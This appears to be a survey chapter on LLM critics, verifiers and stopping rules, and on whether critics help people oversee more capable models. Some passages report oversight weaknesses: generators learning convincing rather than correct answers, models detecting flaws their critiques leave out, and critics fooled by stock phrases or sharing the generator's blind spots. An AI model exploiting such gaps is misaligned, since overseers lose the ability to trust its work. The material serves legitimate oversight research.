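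*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) argues from tests of step-by-step checking that voting can also make a consistent mistake look more certain. On one test with altered solutions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 76.3% without voting and 32.0% with it. Voting can't explain all of that drop, because if single judgments are right 76.3% of the time, a majority of similar judgments should be right on at least half of the items. The individual votes were probably less accurate than the single judgments. Voting was more useful after training, and it helped Qwen3-14B reach the best result for locating errors.

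### Which numbers does calibration supply?

A calibrated score gives q directly, so the system can compare q with the limit without knowing p, a or b. But the system still needs r and d, which a score for the current answer can't provide because they depend on how the generator responds to critiques.

Estimating r and d for individual questions is hard. Wang and colleagues trained small networks to predict both values from each question, but the predictions were too unstable to use individually, so the team averaged them over each benchmark. An average can lead to the wrong decision for an unusually hard or easy question.

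Calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another either. In the first table, an accepted answer has an 82% chance of being right on questions the generator gets right half the time, but only a 33% chance on the hard question. If a and b stay the same, correcting for this only requires a new estimate of p.

The error rates often change too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that critics reject more right answers as problems get harder, while their ability to catch wrong answers doesn't change consistently. Part of the reason is that a critic may solve the problem itself, get it wrong, and reject a right answer that differs from its own. If b, the rate of rejecting right answers, rises from 10% to 40% on the hard question, an accepted answer has only a 25% chance of being right.

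The type of task also matters, even when the checker is a program. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check an agent's work. Averaged over the models, these programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tool-call tasks but 40.2% on coding tasks.

The false acceptance rate also depends on what the generator writes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols or stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. A generator that revises in response to a critic's objections may find such weaknesses by accident, which is one way scores can rise while answers stay wrong.

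A false acceptance rate measured on first answers may therefore be too low for later rounds. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, address this with past runs of the same loop in which every round's answer has been correctly labelled as right or wrong. Their method compares the latest scores with the scores wrong answers received at the same point in earlier runs. It can keep the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted below a chosen level, even if the generator adapts to the critic. But the guarantee requires new runs to resemble the old ones, so a new generator or a new kind of task requires new labels.

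### What if there is no critique to follow?

The calculations for a single answer have used the same r and d after an acceptance as after a rejection, which is probably the least realistic assumption in the model. A rejection comes with a list of faults for the generator to work on, but an acceptance may come with only praise. If the generator leaves an accepted answer unchanged, r and d are both zero and the extra round achieves nothing.

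The system could tell the generator to revise even after the critic accepts an answer, but the repair rate would probably be lower. If the accepted answer is wrong, the critic has missed the flaw and can't help the generator find it. Even so, a low repair rate may be enough on a hard question. If an accepted answer has a 33% chance of being right and revisions spoil 10% of right answers, revising raises expected accuracy as long as it repairs more than about 5% of wrong ones. If the chance is 95%, revising at the same damage rate lowers expected accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer.

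Developers can measure these rates by making the generator revise some accepted answers to problems with known solutions. If it rarely fixes the wrong ones, replacing the accepted answer with a fresh attempt won't help either. On the hard question, a fresh attempt has a 10% chance of being right, compared with 33% for the accepted answer. The system could use a different kind of check or return no answer. If a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right one does good, returning nothing is better than returning an answer with a 33% chance of being right.

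## Which stopping rules have been tested, and how well do they work?

Tests of stopping rules have mostly shown that they save computation. There is much less evidence that they produce more correct answers, partly because the headline gains often come from comparisons with a weak alternative. For example, one gain of 60.6 percentage points comes from a test in which revision usually made answers worse, and never revising did about as well as the rule.

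Simple stopping rules have worked about as well as more complex ones. Stopping when most reviews accept the answer did nearly as well as a rule that estimates the gain from another round. In another study, always stopping after three rounds produced the same quality as waiting for the drafts to stop changing, and used less compute. Using a critic to choose among separate attempts improved correctness more clearly than deciding when to stop revising.

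### Several rules on the same drafts

In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu and colleagues tested a rule called VRR-Stop against simpler ones. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 500 GSM8K problems, revised its answers, and acted as the critic, reviewing each draft eight times. The researchers applied every rule to the same saved drafts.

| Stopping rule | Right answers | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
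| Never revise | 70.0% | 0 |
| Revise once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop when at least 5 of 8 reviews accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 7 of 8 reviews accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Stop when another revision isn't expected to help (VRR-Stop) | 72.2% | 0.72 |

One revision did so much damage because this was a stress test. The researchers made the revisions more random than usual and changed a number or a condition in the copy of the problem that the model used for revising. The critic and the final grading still used the original problem.

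In one case, the model's first answer was correctly $75 for 150 minutes charged in 10-minute intervals. Only four of the eight reviews accepted it, so it went back for revision. The altered copy gave the interval as 17 minutes, so the model changed its answer to $40. Six reviews accepted the new answer, and the loop returned it.

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than always revising five times, but only 2.2 points higher than never revising (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8). The test shows that a fixed number of rounds can greatly lower the score when revisions make answers worse, but leaves unclear whether VRR-Stop gets more answers right than never revising.

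Requiring seven acceptances instead of five lowered accuracy by about 13 points, because it sent more correct answers back for revision. A strict rule had helped Dang and colleagues' olympiad system, but that system kept its earlier solutions. DeepSeekMath-V2 can also require 64 acceptances because it keeps a pool of proofs. The earlier olympiad system gave five perfect marks to proofs that were mostly wrong, so even unanimous acceptance does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

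### How VRR-Stop estimates the gain

VRR-Stop uses the gain formula from the previous section. It estimates q, the chance that the current draft is right, and revises only while q is below r/(r + d). In the stress test, the first revision repaired 32.0% of wrong answers (r) and spoiled 78.6% of right ones (d), so the limit on q was 29%.

The estimate of q starts at the share of first answers that are right, and each of the eight verdicts raises or lowers it. In the stress test, a single review accepted 36.4% of wrong drafts (a) and rejected 17.7% of right ones (b), so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the draft is right by about 2.3, and each rejection divides them by about 3.6. If q starts at 70%, four acceptances and four rejections lower it to 27%, which is just low enough for the draft to be revised. Five acceptances and three rejections raise it to 75%, and the loop stops.

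If the draft is revised, the new estimate before any further reviews is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)r.

The eight reviews of the new draft then update this estimate in the same way.

With these rates, the rule for a first draft is just a majority vote. This explains why stopping at five acceptances, which doesn't require estimates of the four rates, did almost as well as VRR-Stop.

VRR-Stop estimates r and d from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts from before and after revision. It estimates a and b without labels, by assuming that right and wrong drafts are accepted at different rates and finding the pair of rates that best fits the votes. In the stress test, this method underestimated a by about 19 points.

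The inaccurate rates may have helped, since giving the rule the true rates lowered its accuracy from 72.2% to 69.4%. Underestimating *a* makes each acceptance look like stronger evidence, so the loop stops sooner, which helps when most revisions do harm.

### What if the critic can barely tell right from wrong?

VRR-Stop can fail badly when the critic's verdicts carry little information. Wu and colleagues measure that information with J = 1 − a − b, the critic's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. They also tested a more cautious fallback, VRR-Guard, which keeps the first draft unless a later one gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. The table shows the percentage of right answers in seven settings.

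| Setting | Never revise | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, ordinary revision | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3B, stress test | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 7B, stress test | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, stress test | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress test | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
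| Single tool calls | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

With Llama, the critic accepted 39% of right drafts and 36% of wrong ones (J = 0.03), so VRR-Stop could barely use its votes to tell them apart. VRR-Stop estimated that the critic rejected 8% of right drafts, when the true figure was 61%. It therefore treated many rejected drafts as wrong and had right answers revised into wrong ones. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 examples to 8% with 300.

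VRR-Guard avoided the collapse because it needs no estimates of the error rates. But it lost some accuracy where revision was useful, and the researchers chose its five-vote margin by trying different values on these same seven settings. They propose switching to VRR-Guard when a small labelled sample shows that J is near zero, but they tested the two rules separately and not the switch between them.

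Compared with never revising, VRR-Stop scored higher in two settings, the same in two and lower in three. Its clear success was with ordinary revision, where the first round corrected 42% of wrong answers and spoiled only 2% of right ones. But always revising five times scored even higher in that setting.

Rates from the first round can also go out of date. In another test, short token limits cut off many first drafts, and two revisions raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. The researchers then began altering the problem, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth round. VRR-Stop finished at 69.3%, well below the 87% from stopping after two revisions, because its estimates did not account for the change.

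### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

A loop can also stop when successive drafts mean nearly the same thing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this rule on 60 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. An 8B model wrote the answers and a second copy of the model criticised them, for up to six rounds.

After each round, a small local model turned the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The loop stopped when the distance between the lists for consecutive drafts was below 0.06 twice in a row. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the answer grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds, and the loop stopped because the last two revisions barely changed its meaning.

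The next table compares each rule with always running six rounds. A model judge scores answer quality from 0 to 1, checking, for example, whether the answer is relevant and supported by the passages. Answers after six rounds scored 0.670.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Change in tokens used | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Stop after three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
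| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Combine these signals with a quality score each round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring draft afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

Watching for changes saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved more. Returning the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of the practical rules, though the difference from six rounds could be due to chance. These questions have short answers, so revision may have had little to improve.

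The critic never approved a draft early, so stopping at the first approval saved no rounds. Scoring every draft reduced the number of rounds but more than doubled the number of tokens used, because the judge used more tokens than the skipped rounds would have.

Shrivastava concludes that finding the best draft is harder than saving computation. The 0.115 gain in the last row is probably too optimistic a target. The same noisy judge both picked the best draft and supplied its final score, so some drafts won because the judge happened to score them too high.

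The fact that an answer has stopped changing is also weak evidence that it is correct. In Klissarov and colleagues' example, a model repeated a wrong answer word for word after receiving a specific hint. A rule that stops when the meaning no longer changes could save computation in such a case, but the answer would still be wrong.

### A score threshold for coding agents

A critic for coding agents can score a whole attempt, including the commands the agent ran and the files it edited. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a critic on real use of OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents.

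The dataset contains 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished. Few segments had a known outcome, and about 4% had a label for code survival, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remained in the final merged code. Survival is an imperfect measure of success, but it can be calculated separately for each segment, whereas all segments that contributed to a merged pull request get the same credit for the merge.

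To learn from the 96% of segments without outcome labels, the researchers defined 24 behavioural signs. Thirteen describe the agent's faults, such as skipping tests or repeating a failed command. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical failures, such as a network outage. OpenAI's o3 marked the signs in each segment without seeing the outcomes. The researchers then trained a 4B-parameter critic to predict the signs in every segment, and also to predict success in the few segments with outcome labels. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

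Critics trained only on benchmark tasks predicted real outcomes no better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. They scored 0.48 for whether pull requests were merged and 0.45 for code survival. Training on real work and the behavioural signs raised the AUROC for code survival to 0.69.

On benchmarks, attempts with an incomplete implementation were 21 percentage points less likely to succeed than others. In real work, an incomplete implementation made almost no difference to code survival, perhaps because users often asked the agent to finish the job or finished it themselves.

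### Did early stopping really gain 17.7 points?

Wang and colleagues tested early stopping on SWE-Bench Verified, using eight attempts per task, four by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by one running Claude Opus 4.5. The attempts were separate, not revisions of earlier ones. The system went through them in random order and kept the first one the critic scored above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over choosing an attempt at random, using an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight.

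The 83% reduction in attempts is relative to making all eight, but the 17.7-point gain is relative to choosing an attempt at random, which requires making only one. Compared with a single attempt, the critic's rule gets better results but uses about a third more attempts.

The size of the gain from stopping early is also puzzling. Choosing the highest-scoring of all eight attempts gained less, 15.9 points, even though it uses far more information. Stopping early also gained 12.9 points with a critic trained only on benchmarks, even though the attempt that critic scored highest out of eight was correct 12.3 points less often than a random choice. One possible explanation is that the early-stopping results and the random baseline cover different sets of tasks.

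The 15.9-point gain in success rate, from 57.9% to 73.8%, is for the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. On the other 352 tasks, all eight attempts had the same result, so choosing among them made no difference. Over all 500 tasks, the gain is therefore about 4.7 points.

Learning the behavioural signs also made the critic more consistent across agents. When choosing among four attempts, a critic trained only on code survival gained 7.0 points with Sonnet but lost 8.1 with Opus. The critic that also learned the signs gained 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus.

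In the OpenHands product, a low critic score can stop a run early or make the agent try again, before a separate code reviewer and a testing agent check the changes, according to OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026). In its documentation, OpenHands calls the critic experimental and warns that its scoring and default models may change.

In an example from OpenHands, an agent with a low score gets a message listing its predicted chance of success (52%), the round number (first of three) and likely problems, including insufficient testing (82%). The message ends with an instruction to check every requirement and finish the task. The threshold in this example must be above 52%, slightly stricter than the 0.5 used in the experiments. Unlike in the experiments, the agent continues its existing work instead of starting again, so their results don't show how often this loop would repair or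 spoil the code.

### What does a statistical guarantee cover?

A stopping rule's threshold can come with a statistical guarantee about something other than correctness. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents such a rule for models that reason at length before answering. It uses a small classifier rather than a critic. After each reasoning step, the classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether stopping now would give the same answer as reasoning to the end.

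The researchers choose the threshold using a separate set of calibration questions. They start with the most cautious threshold and measure how often it leads to a different answer from full-length reasoning. If that rate is low enough to rule out chance as the explanation at the chosen confidence level, they try a less cautious threshold. They continue until one fails the test, and use the last one that passed.

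For example, suppose there are 450 calibration questions, up to 10% disagreement is acceptable, and the test allows a 10% risk of passing a threshold that is too lenient. A threshold would then pass with up to 36 disagreements, or 8%. The margin between 8% and 10% allows for luck in the choice of questions.

The guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of calibration questions, and only if those questions resemble the ones the model will face in use. The recommended version also controls only agreement between the early answer and the one the model would give after reasoning to the end. If that later answer would be wrong, the model can stop early with the same wrong answer without breaking the guarantee.

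This version doesn't need an answer key. A version that predicted correctness instead was overconfident, partly because the test included problems the model couldn't solve at any length.

On held-out questions from the same collection, the method cut reasoning by up to 60% while preserving accuracy. On three other benchmarks, the reduction was at most 20%. In one example, the model first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48. The classifier's estimate was 0.72 then, fell to 0.48 as the model rechecked its work, and rose to 0.99 when the model reached the same answer again.

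A guarantee about correctness requires labelled errors, and accurate models make few. In an example from *Certified by Abstention* (2026), Qwen3-8B got about seven of 74 calibration problems wrong. The method could certify answers at the chosen error rate only if the 58 highest-scoring solutions contained no errors, which is unlikely with a score whose AUC is near 0.6. The guarantee also counts cases where the method certifies nothing, but users act only on the certificates it issues.

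### Can training improve confidence and abstention?

A threshold on a model's confidence works only if that confidence reflects how likely the model is to be right. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, tried to improve this by training models on critiques of their own stated confidence. GPT-4o wrote the critiques by comparing a model's reasoning with a reference solution and explaining whether the model's confidence was too high or too low. The model then learned to produce these critiques itself, training on about 2,000 questions.

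Training helped a little, but not enough to make the model's confidence usable as a stopping rule. On altered competition mathematics problems, the average gap between Qwen2.5-7B's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.609 to 0.588, and its AUROC rose from 0.571 to 0.593. The model's accuracy rose by about two points, which is enough on its own to explain the smaller gap. Without training, asking the model to reconsider its confidence left the gap at 0.610.

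For a second model, which reasons at length, AUROC on the same problems rose from 0.274 to 0.328. Both figures are below 0.5, so confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Zong and colleagues found larger improvements on questions that require combining several facts.

Another approach is to train a critic and return no answer when its score is too low. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, did this with a critic called Mirror-Verifier. A small model wrote the training critiques by comparing solutions with correct solutions, and the researchers kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. When about 75% of the solutions in this stage were wrong, the critic learned to reject everything. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

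In use, the generator writes 16 solutions to each problem and the critic reviews each one 16 times. A solution's score is the share of reviews that accept it. The system chooses an answer by a vote that gives more weight to higher-scoring solutions, and abstains if the chosen answer's average score is below 0.20.

Yang and colleagues used an "honesty score", which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, then multiplies the average by 100. The middle column below is calculated from the system's accuracy when it had to answer every question, which helps separate the effect of better choices from the effect of abstaining.

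| Generator and critic size | Ordinary majority vote | Critic's choice, always answering | Critic's choice, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.4 | 16.4 | 32.7 |
| 7B | 23.6 | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Most of the improvement came from abstaining. With the smaller models, the critic raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2%, which added 5 points to the honesty score. Abstaining added another 16 points. It can't produce more right answers, but here it withheld many more wrong answers than right ones.

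The 0.20 cutoff also shows that the critic's score is not a calibrated probability. Under this scoring system, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, so a calibrated score would need a cutoff of 0.50. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also cites evidence that models often fail to abstain when they are most uncertain, which is when abstaining matters most.

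## Can critics help people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

Critics can help people find errors they would otherwise miss, but nobody has shown that this help is enough for people to supervise a system much more capable than they are. In some trials, people with AI help did little better than the AI alone, because they accepted its good advice but rarely caught its mistakes.

A weaker critic can sometimes improve a stronger generator's work, mostly on tasks where researchers know the right answers. But stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. If people reward answers that look right, a generator may also learn to produce convincing answers instead of correct ones.

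### The argument and its weak points

The case for critics depends on the assumption that finding a fault is easier than producing the work, and that checking a fault is easier still once someone has pointed it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give an example from a logic puzzle. A model has to set nine letters to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. One condition requires at least one of the following to hold: g is false, f is true, or a is true. The model's answer broke it by making g true and both f and a false. Finding a valid answer can take a long search, but finding a broken condition takes one pass down the list, and a person can check that condition in seconds once the critic has named it.

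If most work is like this, a person could supervise a model that does things the person can't, because the critic would find the faults and the person would only have to confirm them.

Critics can fail to help in several ways. Some faults, such as a missing case in a long proof, are as hard to find as the work is to do. The critic may also detect that something is wrong without being able to explain it. Even a clear explanation may be too hard for the person to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change, where judging the plan raises hard economic questions that depend on predictions about the climate.

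A critique can show that an answer is wrong by pointing to a fault that a person can check. When the critic finds nothing, the answer may still be wrong, and easier checking doesn't help because the person has no fault to check. They are relying entirely on the critic's search.

The evidence that checking work is easier than producing it is also weaker than it can look. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would have the same share for both, so the result shows only that the models did better than if they had approved everything.

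### Can a model explain the faults it detects?

Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

People then looked for faults in summaries, with or without eight critiques from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another person had hidden. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. They also found more valid faults overall with the critiques, 0.96 per summary compared with 0.62, and about the same share of their complaints was valid in both cases. Even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task that they can do unaided in about ten minutes.

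The same study compared what a model can generate, what it can recognise as flawed and what it can put into words. The researchers measured all three by the quality of the answers they led to:

- For generating, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For recognising, the model wrote two answers, estimated how likely each was to contain a flaw, and kept the better one.
- For explaining, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was, and the answer with the less serious fault won.

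In an invented example, 50% of a model's single answers are good. When the model chooses among several answers using its own estimate of their quality, 62% of the chosen answers are good, but when a person chooses using the model's critiques, only 56% are. The six-point difference is the part of the model's judgment that its critiques don't convey.

This difference matters for oversight because a person can check a stated fault but not an unexplained score. If a model can detect a flaw in its own answer but no critique describes it, a person may approve the answer. Training on that approval will then make similar answers more common.

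Saunders and colleagues found that a model's own estimates of quality did better than its critiques for summaries and logic puzzles, but worse for addition and reading comprehension. The gap for summaries stayed about the same size as models grew. Such a gap doesn't always mean that the model knows about errors itfails to report, because it could mark down a summary after recognising the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes, without having noticed any particular error. The comparison also favours critiques slightly, because a person throws out the invalid ones.

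### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. They trained it on human preferences, so people had to judge critiques of code they might not fully understand. To address this, the researchers had people insert bugs into the code.

Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the code, aiming for bugs it missed at least once in three tries. Each contractor then ranked their own description of the bug together with three model-written critiques. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

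The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. They roughly estimated that matching CriticGPT's detection of planted bugs with a larger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computation in the initial training.

Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the same code without help and typically spent 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. People preferred critiques by models to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural errors in ChatGPT's code, and in over 80% on planted bugs. An earlier reviewer had already noticed the natural errors, so this test couldn't show how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

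Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem should substantially lower the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

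### Person and critic together

People who wrote reviews with CriticGPT seldom added comments of their own. Their reviews were much more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone.

The people therefore contributed mainly by removing bad comments. That is valuable, but it does little about errors that the critic misses.

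CriticGPT could also trade completeness against false alarms through a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each of its comments begins by quoting the code it refers to, and the search uses this format to make it keep looking for problems:

1. The system forces the critic to begin a quotation, and the critic writes four possible continuations.
2. The reward model scores them and keeps the best two.
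3. The system forces each of these to begin another quotation, and the critic again writes four continuations of each. It does this for three more rounds, which gives 28 critiques in total.
4. The system picks the critique with the highest value of R + λh, where R is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages and λ sets how much each extra passage is worth.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, and another quotes five and scores 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising λ makes the critic find more real bugs but also report more false ones, and λ can be changed without retraining the critic.

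McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. They also didn't test whether a model trained on assisted reviews would write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own, which could make the training worse.

### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical use, partly because it couldn't see the rest of a project. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it for code review improved it further.

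The researchers argue that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost to the reader. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its value is

pS − V − (1 − p)F,

where S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that could save an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. One that could save only 10 minutes needs more than a 75% chance.

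By October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the figure was 46%, compared with 53% for changes written by people.

Trębacz and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer still works well on AI-written code. But the reviewer makes no comment when it misses a bug, so these figures can't show how many it misses. This matters because Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model and may have the same blind spots.

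Another of their tests gives more reason for concern. They measured how many known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used, which supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it. But it consistently found fewer of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as it got less computation. All of the bugs came from comments by an earlier reviewing model that people had confirmed, so the test left out any bugs that model had missed.

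The researchers warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee. A reviewer that doesn't report doubtful problems is easier to work with, but a clean review from it is weaker evidence that the code is correct. For checking a model's work during training, they instead recommend a reviewer that catches as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

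A person can correct a critic only by disagreeing with it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested when people do this. People recruited online checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini, and some had help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a typical person.

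The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, while a majority vote of people working alone got 71.3% right. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then varied how much of the AI's work people could see. The table shows individual accuracy on the same 280 sentences.

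| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Below 61.5% |

The full explanation helped most when the AI was right, but it misled people when the AI was wrong. Showing only the evidence also helped when the AI was right, and it did no harm when the AI was wrong. With only the evidence shown, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

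Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since the people who saw the evidence took part later than those without help. By the final round, people had become better at the task, and combining their unaided votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing them the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full explanation, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

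A trial on a wider range of tasks found less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and the best combination of its answers with people's got 69.3%. There was little room for improvement because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

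The researchers showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but where the AI was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

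Another method split each question into smaller questions and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. It helped with long texts but not with detecting deception, the task closest to supervising a model that might be hiding something. The smaller questions tended to be about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

The results were better in a trial of legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked individual legal requirements with an AI assistant's recommendations. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes and generally did better than either the assistant or people working alone, but they still accepted some bad recommendations that people without help would have rejected. The results may have been better because each requirement was a separate, well-defined question.

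### Would a critique of the critique help?

If a critique is too hard to check, another critic could review it, as in meta-verification, and a person could judge that review instead. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates on multiple-choice questions that a model answered better than they did. At each level, the graduates read the model's latest output and the earlier ones, then gave their own answer. The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-72B.

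| Latest output people read | People, mathematics | Model's output, mathematics | People, English | Model's output, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | | 34.4% | |
| Answers | 68.8% | 63.3% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Critiques | 70.3% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| Critiques of critiques | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

In five of six cases, people were more accurate than the output they were reviewing, which is encouraging. But most of their improvement came from seeing the model's answers, and further levels of critique had no consistent effect. Each subject had only 64 questions, so one question changes accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, and several differences amount to one or two questions.

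The researchers also left out questions that the model always got wrong. Those are the hardest cases for oversight, because no correct answer is available for comparison. In a separate test without people, Qwen2.5-14B reviewed pairs of answers. When both were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

### Can a weaker critic oversee a stronger generator?

A critic weaker than the model it reviews may still give useful advice, since it can point out a missing condition without being able to solve the problem. Small critics helped larger generators in work on self-trained verification, although CTRL's critic was less useful to GPT-4o than the untrained model was on one benchmark. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested the idea directly by having a stronger model revise its answers after reading a weaker model's critiques.

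| Generator and weaker critic | Task | One answer, no critique | After one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics gain is only two problems out of 60. The gain in following instructions is much larger, but the test didn't include revision without a critique, so the gain may have come mainly from the generator taking a second look at the instructions.

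Another of the paper's results supports this. The researchers reused critiques that had previously led the generator to change a right answer to a wrong one, where they could find any. They counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On the instruction tasks, the generator solved 77.8% without revising, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with the bad ones. A critique that spoils one answer can still improve another, but most of this gain doesn't seem to depend on good advice. On the science tasks, however, the bad critiques produced no gain.

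*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* compared Llama-3-70B's revisions of its own answers with and without critiques. The revisions were better with critiques than without them when the critics were trained on the quality of revisions, but worse when the critics were trained on preferences between critiques.

These favourable results depend on a way to measure an answer's quality. For example, the filter that *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* used to choose critiques for training can't help a supervisor who can't tell whether a revision is correct.

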